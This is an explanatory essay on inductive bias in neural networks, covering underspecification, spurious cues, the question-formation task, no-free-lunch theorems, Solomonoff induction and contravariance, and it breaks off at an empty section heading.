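# Inductive bias and how neural networks behave where training leaves the answer open

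## When training data leave the answer open

Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one function over others that fit its training data equally well. The term comes from machine learning, the field that builds programs that improve from examples, but it applies to any learner, including people. It matters especially for neural networks, the systems behind current image classifiers and chatbots, because a large network can compute a huge variety of functions and any finite set of examples is consistent with many of them. Training produces one of these functions, and even functions that give the same outputs on the training examples may give very different outputs on other inputs.

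The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a case in which researchers trained an agent, a program that acts in an environment, to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Throughout training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had required the same behavior, so the researchers could not tell from the agent's success which of the two it had learned.

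### Training a network and testing it

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a neuron, the building block of a network, as a function that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A network arranges many neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. The number of layers, their widths and the choice of fixed function make up its architecture.

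To train the network, a developer collects m example inputs xᵢ with their correct outputs yᵢ and chooses a loss L, a number that grows as the network's output Φ(xᵢ) departs from yᵢ. The aim is to make the average loss small:

(1/m) Σ L(Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The optimizer is the rule that changes the parameters to reduce this average. Gradient descent, the simplest such rule, calculates how the average loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Training produces one setting of the parameters, which determines one function from inputs to outputs. The network's behavior on new inputs depends only on this function, and Petersen and Zech note that different weights, and even different architectures, can yield the same one. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer along with all their connections changes the list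 of parameters but leaves every output the same.

A low training loss proves little on its own, because the network may have memorized the examples. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly. Developers therefore set some examples aside and measure performance on them after training. This held-out test is a good check against memorization, but the argument for trusting it assumes that training examples, test examples and future inputs are all drawn independently from a single source, which statisticians call a distribution. Inputs from that source are in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are off-distribution.

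D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the held-out test as a contract that covers only average performance on future data from the training distribution. The formal guarantees of learning theory have the same limit. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) illustrates it with a cow detector. If all the training and test pictures show cows in grassy fields, the detector may rely on the grass, score very well, and miss a cow on sand. A good average can also hide failures within the training distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua imagine two driving models, one of which is slightly better at predicting human steering on wide, empty roads but much worse at rare hazards. That model is more dangerous, but it can have the better average score because hazards are rare.

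### Cats, dogs and a red pixel

The cow detector's mistake is understandable, since cows and grass do go together. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a simpler example. Suppose a network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs and does extremely well, but the top-left pixel of every training image happens to be red. Someone then gives it a photo whose top-left pixel is yellow.

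Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The developer wants the network to compute x, but x XOR y fits the training images just as well. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so this second rule swaps the cat and dog labels when the pixel is yellow.

| Photo | Top-left pixel | In the training data? | Answer under x | Answer under x XOR y |
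|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red | Yes | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Red | Yes | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | Yellow | No | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Yellow | No | Dog | Cat |

The two rules agree on every image with a red pixel and disagree on every image with a yellow one. Collecting more photos from the same source does not help tell them apart, because those photos have red pixels too. Both rules also get the same score on a held-out test from that source.

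Nobody seriously expects a working classifier to fail like this, and Aaronson and colleagues say so. The interesting thing is that the training data cannot justify this confidence. A natural reply is that the reversing rule is needlessly complicated. Aaronson and colleagues answer that a network can represent either rule about equally easily, and that what looks complicated depends on the vocabulary one starts with. They take the point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who posed the puzzle in 1946 and later framed it with an invented word, "grue"; in their version the word means green until January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald observed so far fits "grue" as well as it fits "green", and people who grew up with "grue" as a basic word would find "green" the contrived one. In the same way, one could set up a learner for which the reversing rule came naturally. So even with the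 training data, the new data and the set of available rules all fixed, success off-distribution depends on which rules the learner favors by default. (Their own suggestion is a preference for rules that use few features of the input, for which they prove a guarantee under stated conditions.)

### The question-formation task

The red pixel is a thought experiment. Linguistics supplies an ambiguity of the same form that researchers can put to real networks, and McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, built a widely used version of it. Their networks learn to turn English statements into yes/no questions. "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?", with the auxiliary verb "does" moving to the front. Two rules describe this:

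- MOVE-FIRST: move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- MOVE-MAIN: move the auxiliary that belongs to the main clause.

The rules give the same question for the sentence about the chuckling zebra, because it has only one auxiliary. They give different questions for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", where the first auxiliary, "don't", is inside a relative clause that describes the zebras. MOVE-MAIN produces the correct "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" MOVE-FIRST produces "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?", which is ungrammatical.

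McCoy and colleagues generated their sentences from a small artificial grammar with 75 words. A marker at the end of each input specified whether the network should repeat the sentence or turn it into a question. Training included sentences with a relative clause on the subject, but only with the instruction to repeat them, so no training question could distinguish the two rules. After training, the researchers tested the networks on turning these sentences into questions. Most networks made mistakes somewhere in the longer outputs, so the researchers scored only the first word. "Do" indicated MOVE-MAIN and "don't" indicated MOVE-FIRST. Most of the networks began with one of these two words more than 98% of the time, which makes the measure fairly clear, although a correct first word does not prove that the network learned the whole rule.

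The task comes from an old argument by Noam Chomsky. He held that children rarely hear the separating sentences yet all arrive at MOVE-MAIN, and concluded that people have an innate bias toward rules based on sentence structure instead of word order. According to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (2026), the separating sentences make up less than 0.1% of speech to children, yet children consistently apply the structural rule from about four years and seven months. Whether they could learn it from so few examples is part of the long dispute over Chomsky's argument. The networks could not have learned it from such examples, because the experimenters removed every separating question from the training data. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same design to newer architectures, in both English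 and German.

### Two uses of "inductive bias"

McCoy and colleagues explain inductive bias with an invented word. Someone shows a learner a blue triangle and calls it a "blick". A learner that favors shape will conclude that "blick" means triangle, and one that favors color will conclude that it means blue object. Both learners saw the same example, so the difference must lie in the learners. Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition is very close to this. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, quote it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Bias in this sense is unrelated to prejudice or to the constant inside a neuron, which engineers also call a bias.

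Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational bias, which determines the hypotheses a learner can express, from procedural bias, which determines the order in which it searches through them. In neural networks, representational bias corresponds roughly to the architecture and procedural bias to the optimizer. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), which studies image-generating networks, describes the architecture as determining the class of functions and the optimizer as selecting one function from that class. In practice the two roles overlap, because the architecture also affects the path the optimizer takes.

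So far, "inductive bias" has described a learning procedure. Many papers also use the term for how an already trained model generalizes to new inputs. D'Amour and colleagues write of biases that trained models "encode". *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) measures such a bias in foundation models, which are large models trained broadly and then adapted to particular tasks. It gives a model many small artificial datasets and examines how the model extrapolates from each. If a model trained on planetary orbits has learned the underlying mechanics, its extrapolations should obey them.

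A procedure's bias is a tendency over many training runs, and the bias of a model trained in one of those runs can differ from it. For example, two networks trained by the same procedure from different random starting parameters may treat yellow-pixel photos in opposite ways.

### Underspecified training and misleading cues

D'Amour and colleagues consider a whole training pipeline, from the data to the finished model. They write F for the set of functions the pipeline could choose from, and F* for the subset whose expected loss on the training distribution is about as low as any. They call the pipeline underspecified when F* contains many functions that it could return. This is a problem only when those functions behave differently on other distributions, because the held-out test does not distinguish them. The definition leaves some room for judgment, since someone has to decide how close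 to the lowest loss is close enough.

The simplest illustration from D'Amour and colleagues is a textbook model of an epidemic, with no neural network. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 5 days and β = 0.15 per day with D = 20 days both give growth of 0.1 per day, so early case counts cannot distinguish them. Yet the first pair leads to a peak with about 6% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 30%. D'Amour and colleagues show a pair whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude. In their simulation, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started.

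They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, which they call structural. Their example is a study of skin cancer detection. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. They ran the pictures through a network approved for medical use in Europe. The network cleared 84.1% of the harmless moles without ink but only 45.8% of the same moles with it. They think this was probably because ink was common in the melanoma pictures used for training.

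D'Amour and colleagues argue that in such a case the best in-distribution predictor has to use the ink. The doctor who drew the mark may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the ink carries information about the diagnosis, and a network that ignored it would score worse on the held-out test. That information is missing in the clinic, where the network is supposed to help the doctor decide. The red pixel, by contrast, is the same in every training image and carries no information there, so the sound rule does not reduce accuracy and belongs to F*. But the score does not favor that rule, so the pipeline may return a different one. The cow detector could be either kind of case. Ignoring grass lowers the score if grass helps with half-hidden cows, but not if the cows are always plain to see.

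The distinction matters because a structural conflict forces a developer to give up some measured accuracy or change the data, whereas a developer with an underspecified pipeline could in principle get the sound function without lowering the score. D'Amour and colleagues also propose telling the cases apart by training several times and comparing the runs. A structural conflict should produce the same defect in every run, while an underspecified pipeline can produce different ones. If the runs differ off-distribution, the pipeline left something open. If they all fail alike, the test is less informative, because a strong inductive bias may still have led every run to the same bad rule, as could happen with MOVE-FIRST.

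### Five candidates for what decides

D'Amour and colleagues reason that a pipeline that responded only to in-distribution performance would return an arbitrary member of F*. Real pipelines also respond to other factors. *Exactness at Inference* lists the architecture, its built-in symmetries, the optimizer's tendencies, the scale of the starting parameters and the stopping rule, and says that none of these comes from the data. That is right for two functions that fit the data exactly equally well, but it is often unclear how much a real dataset leaves open. Five candidate influences have serious support, and they can act together.

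A large and varied training set may settle more than it seems to, because it can contain the rare examples that separate one rule from another. The architecture may favor some functions over others, and *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias* (2026) reports that changing one mathematical function inside a small language model had little effect in-distribution but a large effect off-distribution. The optimizer takes a particular route through the possible parameter settings, so it may arrive at one sort of solution when others fit just as well. Pretraining, the broad training that comes before fine-tuning on a smaller set for a particular purpose, may bias a network toward certain rules before it is trained on the ambiguous examples. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, and D'Amour and colleagues found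 that changing it alone can change how a network behaves off-distribution.

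## Why every learner needs a bias

In 1980, in the paper that defined bias, Tom Mitchell argued that a learner with no bias, guided only by its training data, could not generalize at all. Such a learner has no reason to discard any function that agrees with its examples, so it has to keep all of them. For a new input, it can only count how those functions label it, and if there are two possible labels, the count is a tie because half the functions give each label.

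*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into tasty and not tasty. Suppose a learner has tried six of the eight kinds. Four of the 256 sortings agree with what it found, because each of the two untried kinds could be tasty or not. Each untried kind is tasty in two of these four sortings and not tasty in the other two, so the six bowls give the learner no basis for guessing about either.

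### Counting the functions that fit

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general version in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n possible inputs and k possible outputs, there are kⁿ functions that assign one output to each input. If the training data fixes the outputs for m inputs, the other n − m are still free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. Fixing the output for one unseen input leaves kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ functions, whichever output is chosen, so exactly 1/k of the functions that fit the data give each possible output for that input. Cleverer analysis of the data can't narrow these functions down, because they all produce the same training data.

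Their example uses the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. A learner observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 and has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit these observations, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them give each possible value of f(0). Most people would guess 0, because f₁(x) = x fits neatly. But f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, because the added product is zero at all three observed points, and f₂(0) = 9.

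One statistical argument for preferring f₁ to f₂ is that f₁ comes from a much smaller family. This arithmetic has only 361 straight lines but 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and a small family is less likely to contain a function that fits three points by luck. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that f₂ also belongs to a family of 361, the functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b. This family looks rigged because they took its leading terms from f₂ after seeing the data, but neither family has a formal advantage. If the truth is f₁, the lines do well and the cubics badly, and if the truth is f₂, the reverse holds. Learning theory gives a reason to choose a small family, but not a reason to choose one small family over another. Preferring low-degree polynomials isn't a safe rule in general either, since it does very badly on the function that rounds x down to a multiple of ten, which is just as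 easy to describe.

### Equal scores for every algorithm

The same kind of counting gives a more surprising result about scores. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who gets oatmeal three days running and guesses each morning whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier breakfasts turned out. The three breakfasts can turn out in 2³ = 8 ways. An algorithm has to specify a guess for each of seven situations (no data yet, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN), so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms. The table compares two of them, "Repeat" and "Switch". Both guess T on the first day. After that, "Repeat" guesses the previous day's outcome and "Switch" guesses the opposite.

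| History | Errors by Repeat | Errors by Switch |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Repeat is better when breakfasts come in runs, and Switch is better when they alternate. Yet across the eight possible histories, both have an error rate of 0 in one, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one. The same is true of the other 126 algorithms, because every algorithm makes a definite guess each morning. For any given algorithm, a list such as "right, wrong, right" therefore determines the whole history, and each of the eight possible lists corresponds to exactly one history. One of those lists has no errors, three have one, three have two and one has three. If all eight histories are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error rate of 1/2.

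David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the general theorem in the 1990s. It concerns error on inputs outside the training set. For two labels, it states that every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on those inputs, whatever the size of the training set, if one averages uniformly over all the ways the world could label them. Schaffer called this a conservation law, since whatever an algorithm gains on some problems it loses on others. In the finite case the proof is the counting argument again. The labelings that fit a given training set split evenly on every unseen input, so whichever label the algorithm picks is right under half of them. This holds for every training set, so it also holds on average. (The proof counts all wrong labels equally, and the result can fail for other ways of scoring errors.)

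Cross-validation, a standard way to choose among algorithms, holds back part of the training data and picks the algorithm that predicts that part best. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that predicts it worst. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) concludes that anti-cross-validation wins as often as cross-validation over all possible targets, if each win is weighted by its size. Wolpert grants that targets on which anti-cross-validation wins are hard to construct and that no scientist would want to use it, but objects that nobody has written down the assumption that would justify preferring cross-validation.

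### What the theorem proves

The theorem's common summary, "all algorithms are equally good", depends on averaging uniformly over all labelings. Weighting all labelings equally means treating each unseen label as a fresh coin toss, which no amount of data would help predict. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that a tie between algorithms where learning is impossible has little significance for our world, and that anyone who claims the tie should justify the uniform average.

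Wolpert does not claim that the world is uniform. He describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving other results, such as that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it meets. A critic who points out that real problems are not uniformly distributed has therefore not yet shown that they favor the critic's own algorithm over a rival. If one averages over all possible distributions of problems, all algorithms again perform equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this higher average needs to be justified just as the lower one did. Both sides seem to be right, because structure in the world is not enough to show that any particular algorithm is better, and the claim that all algorithms are equal rests on an average that nobody has justified.

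A weaker statement, which doesn't rely on an average, is that for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. So no learner that uses only data is universal. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued this for machines that predict a sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such machine, we can build a sequence by always writing the opposite of its next prediction. The machine is wrong at every step, but a program can generate the sequence, so a second machine can run that program and predict the sequence perfectly. Putnam added that one can always build a machine that learns this sequence as well as everything the first machine could, so there is no best learning machine.

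*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) shows that failure is also far more common than success. A method counts as succeeding on an infinite sequence of bits if, from some point on, it predicts every bit correctly. Any method succeeds on only countably many sequences, which could be numbered first, second, third and so on, and fails on uncountably many. This comparison uses no probabilities over worlds.

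The argument about bias requires only the weaker statement that every algorithm does well in some situations and badly in others where a rival would have succeeded. An algorithm's inductive bias determines where it does well and where it does badly.

### Learning to learn

A learner can get a bias from experience only if it already has a bias about how problems follow one another. Without one, it has no reason to prefer straight lines on the next problem, even if they fitted most of the problems it has met. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying the same counting argument to a series of problems. Suppose the learner has solved m problems and even knows every value of each function. Treat the number of the problem as the input and the whole function as the output, so that there are kⁿ possible outputs. The earlier proof then applies unchanged. Among all the ways the series could continue,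 each of the kⁿ functions comes next equally often, so the solved problems alone give no information about the next one.

Wolpert gives an example with two professors, Smith and Jones. Smith's algorithms have beaten Jones's on most past problems, perhaps because Jones always submits random search. One forecaster expects Smith to keep winning, and another expects a sudden reversal. By the no free lunch theorem, the second forecaster does better in as many possible universes as the first does. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) extends the point to any formal procedure for deciding how to set up an inference. Such a procedure is itself a choice of set-up, so it faces the same problem.

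Even evolution, which apparently started from nothing, seems to need a bias. In a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues, each creature in an infinite population computes one fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18, and survives the day only if it returns that day's input unchanged. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor gets those three right. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only 1 in 19 survivors gets through a day with a new input, which is no better than chance. Selection improves the odds only if functions such as f(x) = x were more common to begin with. Ebtekar and colleagues think real biology started with such a bias, because molecules fall into simple arrangements more often than complicated ones.

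The result also means that pretraining cannot fully explain a network's bias. A network can carry a bias from its pretraining data to a new task, but something other than those data must have led it to generalize from them in one way rather than another.

### Simple in which language?

The usual answer is to prefer the simplest function that fits the data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Applying it requires a measure of simplicity, and the most general one available is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on this idea in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction gives every possible program of length L bits a starting weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then discards programs whose output contradicts the data and predicts with the weighted vote of the rest.

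Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, recommend Solomonoff induction as a compromise between two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that agrees with the observations, and Occam advised keeping only the simplest. Solomonoff induction keeps them all but gives the simpler ones more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that it solves the problem of formalizing optimal induction. No computer can run it exactly, because no program can determine in general which other programs will go on producing output. Wolpert also objects that it does not refute the no-free-lunch theorems. In his view, it assumes a distribution over problems that favors short programs, and some algorithms do better than others under that assumption.

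The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. In ordinary notation, f₁(x) = x is shorter than f₂, but someone could design a programming language in which a single symbol stands for f₂ and f₁ needs a long formula. Goodman's "grue" raises the same problem for ordinary words.

The standard defense is that any general-purpose language can imitate any other using an interpreter program of fixed length. Switching languages therefore changes every complexity by at most a constant, which matters less as the data grow. For a fixed amount of data, however, the constant can determine the predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a suitable choice of language can give Solomonoff's weights any pattern on sequences of a given length.

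Any preference can be turned into a preference for simplicity by assigning each object a code of length log₂(1/p), rounded up, where p is the probability the learner gives that object in advance. An object with probability 1/8 gets a three-bit code, and one with probability 1/1,000 gets a ten-bit code, so the objects the learner expects most have the shortest descriptions. Anyone who uses simplicity to explain why a network learned one function rather than another therefore has to specify the description language in advance.

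### Justification relative to a model

Learning still works despite these theorems, and there are several accounts of why. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the theorems look threatening because they treat an algorithm as a rule whose only input is data. Many standard algorithms also take a model, a set of functions that the user chooses based on the problem. The user openly supplies the bias through this choice, and the fair test of the algorithm is how well it does relative to the model.

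Consider the algorithm that picks the function in the model F with the fewest training errors. If F is finite and the n examples come independently from one source, the expected error of the chosen function exceeds that of the best function in F by at most

√(ln|F| / 2n)

where |F| is the number of functions in F. For 361 functions and 1,000 examples this is about 0.054. An algorithm that picks the function with the most training errors comes just as close to the worst function in F. That is a good reason to prefer the first algorithm, and a similar proof favors cross-validation over anti-cross-validation. The theorems still hold, because a model can be a poor one. The bound depends on F only through its size, so the 361 straight lines and the 361 cubics get the same guarantee although they have no function in common.

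This reply draws on the philosopher Elliott Sober's point about David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that nothing justifies the belief that nature is uniform. Sober accepts that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but denies that they all need the same one. Someone using a model then has to defend only the assumptions specific to that model, which is closer to what scientists do. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this does not defeat the skeptic, since those assumptions rest on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own.

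Wolpert rejects guarantees of this type for another reason. They hold the true function fixed and average over possible training sets, whereas a practitioner has one training set and does not know the function. Wolpert argues that applying the guarantees to the practitioner's situation requires an assumption about which functions are likely. The guarantees also usually count error on all inputs, including those in the training set, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that including them makes little difference in practice.

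As Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge, neural networks pose a further difficulty because it is unclear where the model ends and the method begins. If F contains every function that a large network can compute, it is too large for the bound to be useful, and most of the selecting happens during training.

### Structure that data and networks share

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, criticize the uniform average. Among all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 can be produced by a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. A dataset sampled uniformly therefore almost always has no pattern to find. They use this to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, which states that with uniformly random labels and enough examples, no classifier of limited size can fit the labels appreciably better than guessing.

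Unlike random labels, real labels can often be compressed using a trained network. If the network gives the correct label a probability p, a standard coding method can store that label in about −log₂ p bits. At a probability of 90%, a label that would otherwise take a whole bit takes about 0.15 bits. The network must be stored too, also in compressed form, but only once for the entire dataset. Goldblum and colleagues used this method to compress labels to well below the size that random labels would need, for two standard image collections and most of the spreadsheet-style datasets they tried.

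They also took data on clicks and airline delays, arranged the columns as if they were pixels, and fed them to convolutional networks, an architecture designed for images. Mathematical bounds derived from how far these networks could be compressed guaranteed most of the accuracy they achieved. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real data and neural networks share a preference for low complexity, which would explain why one kind of network works in so many fields. (They also report a preference for simple sequences in language models, even untrained ones.)

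This is strong evidence that the uniform average does not describe the problems people give to networks. Ebtekar and colleagues accept the finding but ask what the complexity is measured relative to and why it should stay low. An argument from past success depends on the next problem resembling earlier ones, and the result on learning to learn leaves that assumption unsupported. The compression evidence also cannot distinguish between rules that agree on the training data, such as the two in the red-pixel example, because the labels compress equally well under either.

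### Competing with every accessible method

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz argues that a predictor can realistically aim to do almost as well as the best method it has access to, though not as well as a method with the future results built in. His proposal, meta-induction, is to judge methods by their record and rely more on those that have done well.

Ebtekar and colleagues develop this idea with a weighted mixture. Let νᵢ(x) be the probability that method i gives to the whole sequence x of observations, and let wᵢ be its starting weight, with weights that add up to at most 1. The mixture gives x the probability

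ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x)

A method's loss is the logarithm of 1 over the probability it gave to what happened. The mixture gives a sequence x probability ξ(x), which is at least wᵢνᵢ(x), the weight of method i times the probability that method i gives x. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of method i by at most log(1/wᵢ). With eight methods of equal weight, the mixture's total loss is at most three bits more than the best method's, however long the sequence is and even if an adversary chooses it.

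They then extend the mixture to all programs, as Solomonoff did, but let the programs consult everything the learner already has, such as stored files, software and the web. They call these resources the learner's information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short pointer to it is enough if the learner owns a copy. The mixture therefore depends on how accessible a method is to the learner, not on an absolute notion of simplicity. The original choice of programming language also matters much less, because a short program can fetch a more convenient language if the learner has access to one. Their main theorem is that a rival's advantage over this predictor is at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks, plus a fixed constant, so a rival that wins by a wide margin must have had part of the answer built in.

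The guarantee is comparative, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may still be inaccurate. In a world without patterns, it fails, as every other predictor does. The predictor is also impossible to compute, so it serves as an ideal against which to compare real systems. The guarantee also doesn't cover what a trained network does off-distribution, because the bound applies to a total over a sequence in which the learner finds out the truth after every prediction. A mixture could mislabel the first few photos with yellow pixels, correct itself, and stay within the bound, but a network whose parameters no longer change can't correct itself this way.

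Researchers have trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction on data from random programs. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the theorems also apply to this approach, since a network that fits the training data perfectly could still behave in any way on new inputs. When such networks generalize well, the architecture or the training algorithm must be part of the reason.

### Rules that use few features

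Aaronson and colleagues offer their sparsity theorem as an answer to Goodman. They describe a stone by two features, the time t and its kind e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" depends on e alone. The "grue" rule gives the same answers before some time T and swaps them afterwards, so it depends on both features. A learner that prefers rules with fewer features chooses the first rule.

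For the theorem, suppose that the correct rule uses at most k of n features. Let d measure how flexible the allowed rules are on any k features. After roughly

(d + k log n) / ε

training examples, ignoring some logarithmic factors, every allowed rule that uses at most k features and fits the examples very probably has an error of at most ε. This is true on the training distribution and also on any other distribution that agrees with it about the features that matter, namely those that the learned rule or the correct rule uses. All other features can change arbitrarily. The proof is short. The two rules depend only on the features that matter, so if the joint distribution of those features stays the same, the rules disagree exactly as often as before. Because n appears only inside a logarithm, a large number of irrelevant features adds little to the number of examples needed.

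In the red-pixel example, if "cat or dog" counts as a single feature, setting k = 1 excludes the reversing rule, which needs two features. With k = 2, the reversing rule is allowed and fits the training data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will carry over once the pixel turns yellow. The theorem therefore shows when a learned rule will carry over, but not that a network will tend to learn the rule with fewer features.

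Aaronson and colleagues also tried the idea on census data, using a simple statistical model instead of a neural network. They trained it on data from Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a penalty controlled how many of 711 columns it used. Accuracy on Texans peaked at 86.8% with about 102 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 702. Over the same range, accuracy on Californians outside the training set stayed between 87.5% and 87.8%. The researchers present this only as an illustration because they could not check whether the data met the theorem's condition.

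Goodman's reply still applies to the choice of features. If we replace e with a feature e′ that equals e before time T and 1 − e afterwards, the grue rule uses e′ alone, while the green rule needs both e′ and t. Aaronson and colleagues respond that the world reaches us through distinguished features, such as separate visual and auditory channels. They also extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few directions in the space of inputs, so rotating the axes no longer matters. That helps with networks, whose first layer usually mixes the input features. But the change from e to e′ is not a rotation, so the account still needs a starting set of features, and having one is already a bias.

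### From some bias to a particular one

If a network reliably beats chance on inputs outside its training data, the counting argument implies that it has a bias that did not come from that data. The theorems do not identify the bias. They treat everything that turns the data into the finished function as a single algorithm, which includes the architecture, the optimizer, the starting parameters and, if the data are for fine-tuning, pretraining. Networks that favor MOVE-MAIN and networks that favor MOVE-FIRST are equally consistent with every theorem here. To find out which rule a given network favors and why, researchers have to train networks, varying one factor at a time.

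## The view that the task and data settle behavior

The case for starting with the data and the task that defines success on them is older than modern neural networks. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, Herbert Simon (1996) distinguishes an artifact's inner environment, its materials and organization, from its outer environment, the surroundings in which it works. If the artifact is well adapted to its goal, an observer can often predict its behavior from the goal and the outer environment while knowing little about the inside. For example, many Arctic animals are white because white is harder to see against snow, an explanation that needs very little biology. Economists likewise predict how a firm will change its prices after a new sales tax by assuming that it maximizes profit, without studying how its managers decide.

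Simon's best-known example is an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe because of the dunes and pebbles in its way. Another small creature with the same home might follow a very similar path. Simon proposes that people are also fairly simple systems, and that their behavior looks complicated because their surroundings are. He counts a person's memories among those surroundings. Most of what a trained network has stored came from its data, so by the same reasoning the data should explain most of what the network does.

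### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, apply this kind of reasoning to neural networks. They call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, which means A cannot have more solutions than B. Many different networks can tell apart two simple shapes on a gray background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories, so two networks that can are more likely to be alike. Cao and Yamins use the term "contravariance principle" for the idea that solutions become less varied as tasks get harder.

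Proponents of this view draw their main evidence from the primate visual system. Networks trained only to categorize objects predict the activity of neurons in several visual areas at least as well as models fitted directly to neural recordings. Evolution and engineering use different materials and methods, so the shared task is a plausible reason for the match.

Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology, and they do not claim that any task has a unique solution. Even when fewer solutions fit, they can still disagree on new inputs. In the oatmeal example, trying a seventh kind of bowl cuts the number of sortings that fit from four to two, but those two disagree about whether the eighth kind is tasty. Recognizing 1,000 species is harder than telling cats from dogs, but if every training photo has a red top-left pixel, a network can do the harder task perfectly and still scramble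 the labels when that pixel is yellow.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems about how similar two networks must be inside. They measure a task's difficulty at a layer by m, the smallest number of neurons that must behave nonlinearly there for the network to solve the task. Suppose that two networks solve the task and that, at two successive layers, a linear map with added constants converts one network's activity into the other's. Under some further conditions, at least m of the d neurons in the first network's earlier layer match individual neurons in the second network, apart from rescaling. If m is 80, the theorem guarantees a match for 80% of a 100-neuron layer but only 8% of a 1,000-neuron layer.

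A second theorem requires a match only at the last layer compared. If the networks are also minimal, which roughly means that no layer has redundant neurons, the match extends back through the earlier layers, except for rare parameter settings. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that, for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable. They leave checking whether real networks are minimal to future work. Real networks may not be, since a network that can memorize random labels has more capacity than it needs.

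The theorems also compare the networks' activity on the task's own inputs. If the top-left pixel is always red, its weight acts like the constant that the neuron adds to its input. Two networks could therefore match neuron for neuron on every training photo and still respond differently to a photo where that pixel is yellow.

### Predicting errors from the training task

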